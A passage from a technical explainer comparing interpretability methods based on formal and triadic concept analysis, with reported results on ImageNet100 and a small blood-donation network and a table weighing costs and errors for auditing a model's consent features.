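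To match the lattice to the network's depth, they cluster the images at each block of layers and count the classes in an average cluster. They assign each lattice level to the earliest block where this count is no larger than the average extent at that level. If an average cluster contains 30, 12, 5 and 2 classes in four successive blocks, a level whose concepts cover 14 classes on average goes to the second block.

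On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the lattice model reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for a standard model that predicts all the attributes in one layer. A hierarchy that GPT-4 wrote did about as well (91.5%), so the gain doesn't seem to require formal concept analysis. When Vemuri and colleagues switched off 1% of the attributes, accuracy fell to 60.6% with the lattice but only to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. They take the large fall as a sign that the lattice model bases its answers on the attributes, though this reliance also makes the model fragile. On a set of animal photographs, neither model lost even one percentage point.

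An auditor can't use this method to discover how an existing model represents consent, because the training imposes the order. The class groups also aren't always formal concepts. If one concept covers dogs and cats and another covers cats and tigers, the training group for "cat" is the union of the two, and a union of extents isn't always closed.

### Adding a third dimension to the table

Triadic concept analysis adds a third dimension, such as time or circumstances, to the table of objects and attributes. A triadic concept consists of three sets, one from each dimension. The table has a cross for every combination of their members, and adding a member to any set would include a combination without a cross.

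In the consent audit, the layer could be the third dimension. The auditor could train separate probes for agreement, information and freedom at every layer and use these as the attributes. Sparse features won't work because each layer has its own. A triadic concept might then show that agreement and information are both readable in layers 6 to 11 on a certain set of scenarios, but it would still describe only which attributes are readable at which layers and on which scenarios.

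*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) uses different dimensions and works from a network's weights. The network has one layer of ReLU units, so it is linear on any region of inputs where the same units are active. Its inputs represent every combination of attributes being present or absent. Schmitt writes the weight of each combination in each region as a binary number and puts a cross wherever a digit is 1. The three dimensions are the region, the combination and the position of the digit. Each triadic concept becomes a small logic tree.

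Schmitt tested this on a network with five ReLU units that predicts from four attributes whether someone will donate blood. The network and its logical version were each right for 74% of people. The method is closer to a circuit than an ordinary lattice is, because the crosses come from what the network computes. But $n$ attributes require $2^n$ inputs, so 20 attributes would require more than a million. Even with four attributes, Schmitt found some of the trees hard to interpret and examined their branches separately.

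### The methods compared

| Method | Scope | Evidence of cause | Handling of exceptions | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer closure test | chosen texts, any number of features | none | one missing cross can change the verdict | one model run per text | accidental closure |
| Attribution graph | one target on one prompt | a hypothesis about the original model | each needs its own graph | about two hours to read by hand | skipped steps, unexplained attention |
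| Intervention on parts | chosen parts and texts | direct | can reveal backup routes | several runs per part and text | effects that random features would also have |
| Probe prompting | one family of prompts | entity swaps with random controls | leaves out features with unstable roles | 14–24 minutes per graph on one GPU, without the swaps | groups that depend on untested thresholds |
| Lattice-supervised training | new image classifiers | accuracy lost when attributes are off | the class table allows none | training a network; 2–37 seconds for the lattice | taking imposed order for discovered order |
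| Triadic analysis of weights | very small networks | computed from the weights | separate trees for different regions | doubles with each attribute | rounding errors, unreadable trees |

Testing for closure takes less time per feature than reading circuit graphs, so it makes sense to do it first. After running the 320 texts once, the auditor can test thousands of later features without running the model again. The 24 graphs for a single feature would take about 48 hours to read by hand, or roughly 6 to 10 hours of computing with probe prompting. It makes sense to save them for features whose closure results are stable across cutoffs and wordings, plus a few that fail the test, since a consent feature that depends on inhibition would be among the failures.
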